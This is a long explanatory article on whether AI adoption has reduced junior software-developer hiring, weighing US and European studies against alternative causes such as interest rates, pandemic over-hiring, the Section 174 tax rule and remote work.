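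This produced 10,599 adopters, which made up fewer than 4% of the firms but had 17% of the jobs. "Junior" here refers to a job's level, which the data company Revelio Labs estimates from its title and the person's work history and age.

From 2015 to 2022, junior employment moved in parallel at adopters and other firms. It then began to fall at the adopters, and after six quarters was 7.7% lower than if it had followed the other firms. Senior employment continued to grow. Hosseini and Lichtinger compared juniors with seniors inside the same firm and quarter, which removes anything that affects the whole firm equally, and found a relative fall of about 10%.

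They then split the change into hires, exits and promotions. The adopters hired far fewer juniors and promoted about as many as before. Fewer juniors left the adopters than left other firms, which offset part of the drop in hiring. If AI were leading adopters to dismiss beginners in large numbers, exits should have risen.

It is harder to show that junior employment fell when firms adopted AI. The main comparison counts a firm as an adopter throughout, even if it first advertised for AI specialists in 2025. About 30 firms a month placed their first such advertisement from September 2021 to the end of 2022, so only about one adopter in twenty had advertised before junior employment began to fall. The fall may have come first because firms were using AI before they advertised for specialists, or because adopters share some other characteristic that explains it. Adopters are much larger than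 other firms, with an average of 543 employees against 107, and more than half of them are in information or professional services.

To deal with this, Hosseini and Lichtinger also lined firms up by the date of their first advertisement. Junior employment began to fall about three quarters later and was 8% lower after two years. But it had been drifting down before the advertisement, and this drift disappeared only when they excluded the information sector, which includes software publishers. They think firms in that sector adopted AI before recruiting specialists. So for software, this test can't show that adoption came before the decline.

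Hosseini and Lichtinger also raise the possibility that firms cut hiring in anticipation of what AI would do, since hiring fewer people is cheaper than dismissing them later. In that case, hiring could recover if the expectation proved wrong. The May 2026 version of their paper adds a model in which AI adoption reduces demand for juniors through task displacement and labour-saving productivity gains, which puts more weight on the explanation that AI is already doing the work.

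### Evidence from Europe

Strict dismissal rules should push more of the adjustment into hiring, as in the German factories, and French evidence is consistent with this. Meng and Chen cite Palladino and colleagues (2026), who found that employers hired fewer young people on permanent contracts into highly exposed jobs and also ended fewer of young workers' permanent contracts in those jobs. However, many French beginners start on fixed-term contracts, which employers can let run out without this showing in the figures for permanent contracts.

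Meng and Chen cite Lodefalk and colleagues (2026), who studied staffing at Swedish employers and were more cautious, not accepting a gap between young and old workers as proof that technology replaced the young. Swedish law generally makes employers dismiss the most recently hired first when there is too little work, so a firm that shrinks for any reason tends to lose its youngest staff. Lodefalk and colleagues treat these seniority rules as an alternative explanation for the gap.

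The clearest contrary result comes from Denmark, where Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of workers' chatbot use to employment records. According to Hosseini and Lichtinger, the study found no effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. Its 2026 version, cited by Meng and Chen, reports no decline among early-career workers tied to adoption. Unlike most of the US studies, the Danish study measured whether workers used AI.

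### Layoffs of exposed graduates

The most direct challenge to the account of fewer hires and no extra exits is a study by Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) at the California Policy Lab, who used unemployment insurance claims to track AI-related job losses. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the result as suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among AI-exposed college-educated workers.

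Brynjolfsson and his co-authors consider this finding broadly consistent with their own, though it seems to point the other way. Both can be true, because a payroll record shows that someone left but not why. Suppose an employer has 1,000 workers each year. In the first year, 150 quit and the employer dismisses 30. In the second, 90 quit and it dismisses 50. The separation rate falls from 18% to 14%, while dismissals rise by two-thirds. People quit less in a weak job market, so one would expect separations to fall even if layoffs were rising somewhat.

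The Stanford result therefore rules out a wave of dismissals large enough to outweigh the fall in quits, but not a modest increase in dismissals. Unemployment insurance claims are better suited to detecting a modest increase, because people who quit usually don't qualify. But claims miss graduates who can't find a first job, since they have no lost job to claim for. Claims also don't show whether a programmer was laid off because of AI, high interest rates or a cancelled product. That uncertainty is greater in California than in most states because its technology industry is so large.

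In line with Hyman and colleagues' finding, Ahn and Carollo report that workers from occupations highly exposed to AI, in industries that use it heavily, made up a growing share of people aged 25 to 64 who had permanently lost a job after 2022. The share grew more among college graduates. Job-loss rates for highly exposed workers also rose slightly in 2025 and 2026, but not by much more than for other workers. Atkinson and Yamco saw no such rise among young people up to September 2025.

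The limited evidence of layoffs mainly concerns people who have been working for some years, while the evidence of reduced hiring is strongest for people trying to start their careers. If layoffs of experienced staff continue to rise, the early-career figures will have captured only the fall in hiring.

### Pay

The prediction about hiring assumes that starting pay is slow to fall. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find in ADP's records that base pay, adjusted for inflation, has followed much the same path in occupations more and less exposed to AI, at every age.

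If firms stop hiring beginners, the young people who remain have been there longer and earn more, so average pay could hide a cut for newcomers. The team therefore looked at new hires separately and found no clear relationship between AI exposure and young people's starting pay. Among people who stayed with the same firm, pay grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs, but this was true at all ages.

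Other sources show slightly more movement in earnings. Tucker finds that young people's earnings grew slightly more slowly in the industries most exposed to AI. Meng and Chen estimate that the earnings of young new hires who stayed at least a full quarter fell by about 3% in relative terms, which is within the margin of error. In Ahn and Carollo's data, which cover all ages, hourly pay used to grow about 0.8 percentage points faster per year for each additional standard deviation of AI exposure. That advantage has roughly halved since 2023.

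Employers are generally reluctant to cut advertised pay, which would explain why they have cut hiring instead. But ADP's figures leave out bonuses and shares, which can be a large part of what technology companies offer. A firm could have reduced a graduate's total pay by thousands of dollars without changing base pay.

### Developers in particular

The published hire and exit rates cover groups of occupations or whole industries, not developers alone. For developers, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's dashboard shows headcount by age. In its 21 October 2026 update, employment is far down among the youngest developers and up among older ones. Customer service representatives show much the same pattern. Among home health aides, whose work AI can do very little of, employment has grown most for the youngest workers.

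The chart for developers shows that the workforce is getting older, but not whether the cause is fewer young hires or more young workers leaving. Exits have not risen among exposed young workers generally, so fewer hires are the likeliest explanation for young developers too. But that group also includes accountants and receptionists, so exits could have risen among young developers without showing up in the overall figures.

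Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that software is a partial exception to the flat pay figures. After ChatGPT's release, base pay grew somewhat faster for developers aged 22 to 25 than for older ones, though the difference had narrowed by 2026. If AI had reduced demand for beginners and nothing else had changed, their pay should have grown more slowly. The researchers suggest that firms may have cut mainly their lower-paid junior posts, which would raise average pay for those left. They also suggest that fewer young people may have been available to hire, which would both reduce hiring and raise pay.

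Evidence from inside software firms is mixed. Baird and colleagues (2026), whom Meng and Chen cite, find that firms adopting Copilot hired more entry-level software engineers. Hosseini and Lichtinger find fewer junior jobs at firms that recruit AI specialists. Firms that adopt Copilot may want their programmers to produce more, while firms that hire people to build AI into their operations may want to do the same work with fewer staff. Copilot adopters could also be growing at their competitors' expense, in which case they could hire more junior engineers while the industry as a whole hires fewer.

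## Whether software jobs are fewer or only junior ones

When firms hire fewer junior developers, the total number of developers may fall, grow more slowly or grow as expected. Suppose an occupation has 1,000 developers, 100 of them beginners, and would normally grow to 1,150 in three years. It might shrink to 900, grow only to 1,030, or reach 1,150 with just 60 beginners. Beginners have fewer openings than usual in all three cases, so researchers can't distinguish the cases from junior hiring figures alone. They also need a count of all developers and an estimate of how many there would otherwise have been.

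### Coder employment since ChatGPT

Crane and Soto provide both for the United States. They define coders by skill instead of job title, counting everyone in the ten occupations that O*NET rates above 2.76 for programming on a scale of 1 to 5. Software developers are the largest of these occupations, but the group also includes database administrators and physicists. In 2022 it made up 3.7% of US employment, or about 5.8 million people of all ages. Crane and Soto tracked the group over eleven years of monthly Current Population Survey data.

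Before ChatGPT's release, coder employment grew by about 4.9% a year, compared with 1.3% for all private employment. Afterwards, growth was 3.9 percentage points lower, or about 1% a year. In industries where more than a tenth of the staff are coders, growth fell from about 6% a year to roughly zero.

Those industries might have slowed for reasons that had nothing to do with coding. A software company that loses customers usually needs fewer salespeople as well as fewer programmers. Crane and Soto therefore built a counterfactual, an estimate of what coder employment would have been if every industry had kept its share of coders as it grew or shrank. The calculation has four steps:

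1. Take each industry's employment growth in a given month, leaving out its coders.
2. Multiply it by the share of all coders who worked in that industry the month before.
3. Add up the results across industries to get the expected growth in coder employment.
4. Chain the monthly figures into a series that matches actual coder employment in November 2022.

Suppose 40% of coders work in computer services, where non-coder employment grows by 5%, and 60% work elsewhere, where it grows by 1%. If coder employment kept pace with other jobs in each sector, it would grow by 2.6%. If it grows by only 1%, the 1.6-point shortfall reflects something that affected coders but not their colleagues, possibly AI.

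After ChatGPT's release, growth in coder employment relative to this benchmark slowed by 3.2 percentage points a year. Other choices of years and industries give estimates between 3 and 6 points. Over three years, a slowdown of 3 points a year means about 500,000 fewer coder jobs than there would otherwise have been. Crane and Soto warn against reading this as 500,000 jobs that AI eliminated from the economy, because many of these workers would have found other work and the method leaves out any demand for labour that AI creates elsewhere.

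The estimated slowdown is more reliable than the counterfactual benchmark. Together, the published estimates imply that the benchmark kept growing by almost 6% a year in the coder-heavy industries after ChatGPT, but in the payroll figures that Crane and Soto also report, total employment in a similar group of industries fell by 1% a year. Noise in the household survey is a likely reason for the gap. An industry that goes from 100 to 110 and back to 100 records growth of 10% and then −9.1%, which averages slightly more than zero, so adding up noisy growth rates from many industries and chaining them tends to push an index upwards. If the drift is steady, it cancels out in a comparison of growth before and after ChatGPT, and the 3-point slowdown remains.

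The result depends partly on which occupations are counted as coding. With a smaller or larger group of coders, nearly all the estimates still pointed to a slowdown, but about half were no longer statistically significant. The timing is also uncertain. Actual employment fell well behind the benchmark only in mid-2024, which would fit a gradual response to better tools, but a statistical test placed a break in June 2022, before ChatGPT's release.

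Crane and Soto also tried the method on older cases. The number of US bank tellers stayed roughly flat after 1980, while the industries that employed them grew. If tellers had kept their share of those industries' staff, there would have been far more of them. Cash machines took over much of their work without reducing their number, partly because branches became cheaper and banks opened more of them. Coders may similarly be a shrinking share of the staff in their industries while their total number still rises.

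### The latest counts of developers

Newer figures for developers alone show faster growth. Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, counts 2.5 million US developers in February 2026, a record and over 400,000 more than when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Their number has grown more than 5% a year, compared with about 1% for coders as a whole.

Both figures can be right if the other coding occupations shrank. Bessen, an economist at Boston University, notes that "computer programmer" jobs have been declining for decades. Some of the growth in developers may therefore come from similar work being done under a newer job title rather than from additional jobs.

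The Bureau of Labor Statistics still expects software jobs to grow, but it has become less optimistic. It projects that employment of developers, software testers and quality assurance analysts will grow by 10% between 2025 and 2035, compared with 3.5% for all employment in its *Employment Projections* (2026). A year earlier, it expected developer jobs to grow by 16%, from about 1.69 million in 2024 to 1.96 million in 2034, according to O*NET's *National Employment Trends*. These projections start from a much smaller count than Bessen's, probably because they rely on a different survey, so his figure can't be used to update them.

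The projected growth in developer jobs also depends heavily on firms refilling vacated posts. Wagedex, a website that republishes the Bureau's figures, lists an average of 95,300 developer openings a year to 2035. About 82% come from people changing occupation or leaving the labour force, and only 17,470 from new jobs. If firms left a fifth of the vacated posts empty, they would cancel about nine-tenths of the projected growth.

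### Whether demand for software grows fast enough

AI could raise or lower the number of developers, depending on how much more software people buy as it gets cheaper. The number of developers equals the amount of software produced divided by output per developer. Suppose AI multiplies output per developer by *A*, the price of software falls in proportion, and each 1% fall in price raises the quantity people buy by about *ε*%. Economists call *ε* the price elasticity of demand. The number of developers then changes by a factor of

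*A*^(*ε* − 1)

If output per developer rises by 50%, firms need about 22% more developers when *ε* is 1.5 and about 18% fewer when it is 0.5. When *ε* is 1, demand grows as much as productivity, so the number of developers stays the same.

Bessen argues that the elasticity of demand for software has long been above 1. Developers' productivity grew by 3.9% a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025, while software output grew by about 9.3% a year. Because output grew faster than productivity, the number of developers rose. Bessen sees no reason why a further 50% improvement would reduce jobs after decades in which better tools and more jobs went together.

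His own figures still imply slower growth in the number of developers. If output keeps rising by 9.3% a year, faster productivity growth cuts that growth from about 5.2% a year to about 3.1%. To prevent this, output would have to grow faster too.

The historical record also doesn't isolate the effect of price. People bought more software after 2003 partly because they got smartphones and started shopping and banking online, and they might have bought more even if software had not become cheaper. Bessen accepts that demand can stop responding to lower prices. 19th-century textile machinery made cloth so much cheaper that employment in the industry rose for more than a century, until people had most of the cloth they wanted and further price cuts brought in few new sales.

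In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) base their argument less on past demand than on what developers do. They divide software work into deciding what to build, executing it, and delivering something for which people are accountable. AI has taken over much of the execution. The other two layers require an understanding of the business and its customers, and someone who answers for mistakes, so they expect those layers to remain hard to automate even as AI improves.

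Surveys have found that developers spend anywhere from 9% to 61% of their time coding, and faster coding speeds up only that part of their work. If coding takes 30% of a developer's time and AI makes it instant, the developer can finish 43% more work, because the other 70% takes as long as before. The gain would be 10% if coding takes 9% of a developer's time and 156% if it takes 61%.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) provides a test of both arguments. The researchers studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier. They used the earlier year because so many developers were already using AI privately that a same-year group would have been a poor baseline.

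The effects shrank at each step from writing code to publishing software. The figures below are for developers who had adopted all three generations of tools: suggestions while typing, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

| Measure | Increase after adopting AI tools |
|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of code changes) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases of finished software | 30% |

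To explain the pattern, Demirer and his co-authors estimate how easily AI's output can stand in for human effort at the next stage. Their elasticity of substitution is 0.25, where 0 would mean that the two are useful only in fixed proportions. In a simplified version with one stage, if *X* is the amount of code, *H* is human work on reviewing and releasing it, and both start at 1, output is

(½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

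With 180% more code and no extra human work, *X* is 2.8 and output rises by 24%. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. The weights of one half are invented, and the full model has several stages, but the example shows why better code generation alone may only slightly increase the amount of finished software.

This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that writing code is not the main constraint, but it is weaker support for their prediction that the main constraint will last. In the same study, releases rose by 10% with suggestion tools and by a further 20% with agents that work alongside the developer, so later tools have loosened that constraint somewhat. If agents learn to check each other's work reliably, companies might let them release more software without a person reviewing it.

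If each developer releases 30% more software, producing the old amount takes 23% fewer developers. Employment stays level only if users want about 30% more software, and in consumer apps they don't seem to. Demirer and colleagues tracked the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, a software download site. The number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the four.

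Consumer apps compete for people's limited time, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, while businesses still have many manual processes that software could take over. The study by Demirer and his co-authors doesn't cover software that companies build for their own use or sell to other companies. Demand for that software could be much more elastic, but they have no data to check this.

Even if both arguments for continued employment are correct, they apply mainly to experienced developers. Firms rarely ask beginners to decide what to build or to answer for the result. Beginners have traditionally made small fixes, which are part of the work that AI has shrunk. Senior colleagues must also divide their review time between beginners' code and the output of AI agents. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expect seniority to affect which engineers gain and which lose.

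### Who the new postings are for

Job postings are the most detailed recent evidence of whom software employers want, although a posting doesn't always lead to a hire. The Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed, classifies postings by the responsibilities and training the jobs involve. Entry-level postings typically ask for up to one year's experience, mid-level postings for two to four, and senior postings for at least five. In the first quarter of 2026, 69.3% of US software development postings were senior and 4.5% were entry-level, the lowest entry-level share of any sector.

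The Indeed Hiring Lab reports that software job postings rose almost 15% between late February 2025, when Anthropic launched Claude Code, and June 2026, while postings overall fell 7%. Senior roles accounted for 71% of the increase between May 2025 and May 2026. That is close to their share of all software postings, so the recovery mostly preserved an already senior-heavy mix. Even after the rise, software postings were 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level.

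Between 2019 and 2025, the senior share of technology postings rose by 9 percentage points, while the mid-level share fell by 7.7 points and the entry-level share by just over one. Because the entry-level share is so small, each point lost is a larger proportion of it. If software's mix changed as much as technology's did, entry-level and mid-level software postings are each more than 40% below their pre-pandemic number, and senior ones less than 20% below. This rough calculation suggests that postings for people with three years' experience have fallen about as much as those for beginners, which would not be expected if first-year training costs alone explained the decline.

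*Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work* (Modestino and Cheng, 2026) found that junior developer vacancies fell by 14% to 15% relative to senior ones after ChatGPT's release, in job advertisements collected by Lightcast. The gap was smaller in related technical occupations, and there was none in mechanical engineering. Iscenko and Curto Millet also used Lightcast data and found that junior and senior advertisements fell roughly in parallel, but they studied occupations highly exposed to AI in general, so their average could have hidden a gap specific to software.

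Modestino and Cheng also found that experience requirements rose mainly because employers asked for more experience within the same job titles. If an advertisement for a "software engineer" asks for three years' experience instead of one, the number of vacancies stays the same, but a new graduate now has little chance of being hired. Some of the missing junior jobs may therefore still exist as jobs for people with slightly more experience.

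Figures on actual hires are starker. In an article from Northeastern University, the venture capital firm SignalFire puts hiring of new graduates and other entry-level staff at 12 large technology companies about 65% below 2019. Engineering hiring across all levels was down only 11%. The 65% covers all entry-level jobs, not just engineering. Still, if engineering hires had fallen evenly across experience levels, junior engineers would account for very little of that drop.

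The recovery in demand may not have lasted. *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026), which draws partly on openings at more than 9,000 technology companies worldwide, reported in November that demand for engineers had stalled. Indeed's figures end in June and cover the United States, so the two sources could differ because of timing, geography or the kinds of firms they include.

### Firms built around AI

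New companies can choose their staff with AI in mind from the start, without waiting for people to leave. Rembrand Koning and Hyunjin Kim compared AI-native startups, which use AI internally and build it into their products, with other young firms. Their sample included startups from 2020 to 2024 backed by the investor Y Combinator. *AI-native startups hire fewer juniors, Harvard finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI-native firms were 25% smaller and had 13% more engineers, and that their share of entry-level workers was about 15% lower. Together, the smaller size and lower entry-level share would mean about 36% fewer entry-level workers.

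The comparison shows that companies can add engineers while offering beginners fewer jobs, but it doesn't show that AI caused the difference. Founders who build AI products may look for specialists that few universities train yet, and investors' enthusiasm for AI may help them pay for experienced people.

Anthropic is a larger example, and one of the few companies to publish figures on its own hiring. Wilmers and colleagues, who reported the smaller junior share of its open technical positions, also tracked its hires and staff. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) quotes their full report, which found that since early 2025 the junior share of technical hires has fallen from 27% to 9%, and the junior share of technical staff from 21% to 14%.

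Anthropic tripled in size while this happened, so a smaller percentage of juniors doesn't necessarily mean fewer of them. If it now hires three times as many technical people as before, it hires as many juniors at 9% of the total as it did at 27%. If its technical staff also tripled, the number of juniors among them doubled, from 21 to 42 for every 100 technical employees it had at the start. On those assumptions, Anthropic has not cut its junior workforce, but almost none of its growth in hiring has gone to juniors.

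华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news summary of Anthropic's internal employment report, describes an April 2026 internal survey in which about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because they used AI. That is slowed hiring, but the answers don't separate beginners from experienced recruits.

Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. It sells the agents it credits with the change, and it was preparing to sell stock when it published the report. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) relays a Guardian story in which outside researchers question Anthropic's motives and the report's framing. The hiring percentages come from personnel records and are harder to dispute than Anthropic's explanation for them. A company that triples in size may need experienced people to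 run new teams whether or not it uses AI.

Other employers have hired more beginners. In software, the clearest case is the firms that hired more entry-level engineers after adopting Copilot. Across occupations, the consultancy PwC finds a new kind of junior job that requires skills employers used to expect from experienced staff, so a graduate may not qualify for a job advertised as entry-level. Openings for these jobs have grown by 35% since 2019, while traditional entry-level openings have shrunk by 10%, Fortune (2026) reports. In the occupations most exposed to AI, 52% of the skills newly appearing in entry-level postings were traditionally associated with experienced workers, compared with 7% in the least exposed.

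## Causes other than AI

Job advertisements in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates that March. A change in US tax law had just made developers more expensive, a hiring boom at technology firms was ending, and much office work had become remote. Any of these changes could have reduced the hiring of young developers.

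### A downturn that began before ChatGPT

The date of the peak comes from the Lightcast data, in which Iscenko and Curto Millet found junior and senior job advertisements falling together. They think AI could not have taken effect as fast as the Stanford results would require. Almost half of the fall that the Stanford team measured among young software engineers and customer service workers came before the end of June 2023, so firms would have had about six months to choose tools, connect them to their own systems, satisfy their security departments and change their staffing. OpenAI did not let other companies build ChatGPT's model into their software until March 2023, and it launched a business version with data protection that August.

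In a September 2023 Census Bureau survey cited by Employ America, a policy group, only 3.7% of US firms said they used AI. The survey probably understates AI use in software, where many developers tried the tools before their employers had a policy on them. But AI could not yet do much of a junior developer's work, so even firms eager to use it had little reason to replace beginners with it.

Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, also found an early downturn in unemployment insurance data. For 22 broad groups of occupations, they estimated the chance that a worker in a given state and month was claiming benefits. That risk is normally 20% to 80% lower in exposed occupations than in others, but the gap began to shrink early in 2022 and has disappeared in some quarters since 2023. After ChatGPT's release, the risk in the most exposed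 occupations stopped rising. Part of the rise was a return to normal, because it started from an unusually low point after the pandemic and the risk has since been close to its earlier level.

Unemployment claims don't include graduates who have never had a job, so Frank and colleagues also studied more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles. The classes of 2021 and 2022 started fewer of the jobs most exposed to AI than the classes of 2013 to 2020 had at the same stage, and the gap opened months before ChatGPT was released. Recent classes were also under-represented in well-paid jobs, which suggests a poor market for graduates in general.

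The Harvard economist David Deming dates the start of the decline in junior hiring to about six months before ChatGPT's release, according to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, he cites a chart of the junior share of new hires in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia, which he reads as showing the share already about 5 percentage points below its 2019 level on the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. The chart comes from Lambert and Schindler's *The Broken Ladder* (2026), which describes the same lines as dipping in 2020 and 2021 and breaking downward only from late 2022. By 2025 the share was 8 to 11 points below its 2019 level, so on Deming's reading between a third and just over half of the fall came after ChatGPT's release.

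Firms might have cut hiring because of what they expected AI to do. A firm has a reason to wait if it is unsure what a trained developer will be worth in three years. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at Wharton, told Fortune (2026) that companies paused entry-level hiring in 2022 and 2023 to see what AI could do. He also said that employers mostly use AI as an excuse for cuts they want to make anyway. Both claims are based on what employers have told him.

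Expectations about AI can explain a hiring slowdown that began in December 2022, which would fit the abrupt drop in hires that *You're (not) Hired* found in Census Bureau records. They can hardly explain one that began in March 2022, when few employers had any reason to think about chatbots. GitHub Copilot became publicly available in June 2022, after job advertisements had peaked, and it could not have worried firms that employed clerks or lawyers. Frank and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Brüll and colleagues showed employers evidence of how much white-collar work AI could automate. The employers raised their estimates but did not change their hiring plans.

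The Stanford team accepts part of the timing objection. In a February 2026 note, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared young workers in jobs more and less exposed to AI, controlling for anything that affected a whole firm in a given month. With that control, the relative decline became significant only in 2024, and they attribute at least part of the earlier decline to other causes. A 2024 start is more consistent with AI as the cause, because AI's scores on software engineering benchmarks jumped that year. But the date is less certain than it looked in February, because the estimates from this regression shrank when the team improved its data.

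### Interest rates

The Federal Reserve raised its interest rate by more than five percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026). Higher rates make investments less attractive, including hiring beginners. The hypothetical junior hire discussed earlier had an expected return of about $9,000 before interest. That return falls to about $6,000 at 5% interest and about $3,000 at 10%, because most of the gain arrives in the third year. Interest barely changes the return on a senior developer whose work covers her salary from the first month. Higher rates can therefore push firms from junior to senior hires without any change in technology.

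The example also suggests that this direct effect is modest, since the hire is still profitable at 10%. Higher interest rates probably matter more in software because they reduce investment in young companies and the budgets of those companies' customers.

Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that the occupations most exposed to AI are also the most sensitive to interest rates. About 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth are in information, finance, or professional and technical services, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed fifth. Job advertisements for exposed occupations also fell more sharply in early 2020, when generative AI could not have been the cause.

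Frank and colleagues found that the shrinking advantage of AI-exposed workers tracked the Federal Reserve's interest rate. Once they allowed exposed occupations to respond differently to that rate, AI exposure after ChatGPT's release explained less than an extra 0.1% of the variation in unemployment risk. When they left the rate out, the effect of AI exposure looked large and highly significant. But their test uses one national rate, so anything else that rose through 2022 and 2023 and then stayed high could have produced a similar result.

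Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether interest rates explain the decline, using estimates by Zens, Böck and Zörner of how strongly employment in each occupation reacts to unexpected rate changes. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 0.179 relative to the least exposed fifth, or about 18 percentage points, and by 0.178 after controlling for sensitivity to rates. AI-exposed occupations were less sensitive to rates on average, since jobs such as construction react strongly to rates and have little exposure to AI.

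Iscenko and Curto Millet cite the same study by Zens and his co-authors for the opposite conclusion, because it found that rate rises hurt workers with easily automated tasks the most. The two readings are compatible if the tasks that were easy to automate before 2020 differ from those that language models can do. But the near-identical Stanford figures are weaker evidence against interest rates as the cause than they seem, because the control's estimates come from before 2020, mostly capture effects on industries that produce goods, and don't separate young workers from old. If the control misses how rates affect a software start-up, adding it would not change the figures even if rates were the cause.

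Tucker found that industries highly exposed to AI were not unusually sensitive to interest rates. He still calculated that monetary shocks may account for up to a quarter of the relative fall in young people's employment through mid-2025. If that share applies to the 12% fall he measured in the most exposed industries, the shocks account for at most about 3 points of it. He found no sign that they could explain the sudden drop in hires.

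The Stanford team also argues that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. Some of that widening is mechanical, because a young age band takes years to shrink after a cut in hiring. Assume that employers permanently cut hiring of young workers in exposed jobs in November 2022, and that 35% of the band has to be replaced each year, as in the earlier example. If the shortfall had reached 15% by July 2025, it would reach about 17% by June 2026 with no further cut. The measured shortfall was 19%. A later cause is therefore needed to explain a little of the widening, and rates can explain the rest only if hiring stayed low even after they came down.

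### Pandemic hiring

Technology firms hired heavily during the pandemic, and job advertisements for software developers peaked in early 2022 before falling steeply. One explanation for the poor job market for beginners is that firms had hired too many people and are correcting for it.

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors tracked young workers' employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI relative to the least exposed fifth. This relative employment peaked in mid-2020 at about 13 percentage points above its 2018–2019 level, and has since fallen by about 30 points, to about 17 below that level. If the fall had been only the end of a boom, it should have stopped when relative employment returned to about its 2018–2019 level in November 2022, but it continued for more than three years.

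The mid-2020 peak came when shops and restaurants were cutting staff and office workers were keeping their jobs. The software boom came later, so the peak may have had little to do with a hiring spree. A firm with too many developers might also hire fewer beginners than normal for some time, which would push the early-career group below its old level.

Over-hiring can reduce later hiring only until the surplus is gone. A firm with 20% too many developers that loses 10% a year and hires nobody returns to its intended size in under two years, or in two and a half if it loses 7% a year. A complete freeze that began in spring 2022 would have removed the surplus by late 2024, even at the slower rate. A partial freeze would take longer, so over-hiring could still have reduced hiring in 2025, but it is an increasingly poor explanation for weak hiring in 2026.

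The calculation also assumes that, without AI, young exposed workers would have stayed at their 2018–19 position. Employ America finds that recent graduates already had higher unemployment than the rest of the working-age population before the pandemic, and that their advantage in employment rates had been shrinking since the 2010s. If young exposed workers were already in a long decline, their position would have fallen below the 2018–19 level even without AI, and that decline would account for some of the 17 points.

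The Stanford gap barely changes when computer occupations are excluded, but that test doesn't measure how much of the fall among developers was a correction. In the February note, the team attributes the steep decline in young developers' employment to various factors.

### The tax rule on software costs

Before the 2022 tax year, US firms could deduct the cost of developing software, including developers' salaries, from their taxable income in the year they spent the money. Section 174 of the tax code then required them to spread the deduction for domestic work over five years.

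A start-up that earned $1 million and spent all of it on developers would have had no taxable profit under the old rule. Under the new rule, it could deduct only a tenth of that spending in the first year, because the law treats the spending as if it happened halfway through the year. It would owe 21% federal tax on the remaining $900,000, or $189,000, which it doesn't have. It could deduct the rest in later years if it survived. For a large profitable company, the rule is more like a forced loan to the government.

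Frank and colleagues list the rule among the possible causes whose timing fits the decline, but only as a hypothesis, since they know of no peer-reviewed estimate of its effect on employment. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors think their results excluding technology firms and computer occupations count against this explanation. Those results show that the rule can't explain the decline among receptionists, but it could still explain part of the decline among developers.

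Two other facts limit the tax rule's role. It applied equally to senior and junior developers' salaries, so by itself it gave firms little reason to prefer one to the other. The junior share of new hires also fell by similar amounts in the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia, where most employers don't pay US tax. This comparison is less useful for judging the effect of interest rates, because those countries' central banks also raised them in 2022.

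Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic work in July 2025, for tax years starting that year, but junior hiring did not recover in the year that followed. The Stanford shortfall for young workers in exposed jobs kept growing, and young developers' employment was still far below its 2022 level in October 2026. Advertisements for software jobs rose, but according to Indeed's figures the rise began several months before the law changed, and most of the added posts were senior. The earlier rule may still have deepened the slump in 2022 and 2023.

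### Remote work

Remote work raises the cost of training beginners, because senior colleagues find it harder to supervise people they don't sit with, and beginners learn more slowly. Lambert and Schindler built a model of a firm's choice between junior and senior hires around these two effects. In a simplified form, the value of a junior to the firm is

*V*ⱼ = (*u* + *λVₛ*) / (*r* + *λ* + *δ*)

where *u* is what the junior adds in a year after her wage and the senior time she takes up, *Vₛ* is the value of a senior, *λ* is the rate at which juniors become seniors, *δ* is the rate at which they leave and *r* is the interest rate. If juniors and seniors are equally hard to recruit, the junior share of hires is *V*ⱼ / (*V*ⱼ + *Vₛ*).

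If *Vₛ* is 100, *u* is 5, *λ* is 0.25, *r* is 0.05 and *δ* is 0.15, a junior is worth about 67 and 40% of hires are juniors. If remote work then takes up senior time worth 5 more a year and slows learning so that *λ* falls to 0.2, a junior is worth 50 and the share drops to 33%. AI could cause the same drop without remote work by reducing the value of a junior's output by 7.5 a year. Under the training argument, junior hiring falls in both cases, so a fall that fits the argument is not evidence for AI in particular.

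#### The evidence that remote work matters more

Occupations that are more exposed to AI also tend to be more exposed to remote work. Lambert and Schindler report a rank correlation of 0.77 between the two, measuring exposure to remote work by the share of job advertisements that offered it in 2021 and 2022. Software developers are near the top of both rankings, and electricians and janitors are near the bottom. The correlation leaves roughly 40% of the variation in one measure unrelated to the other, and any attempt to separate their effects has to rely on that part. Deming gives lawyers as an example of an occupation more exposed to remote work than to AI, and receptionists as an example of the reverse.

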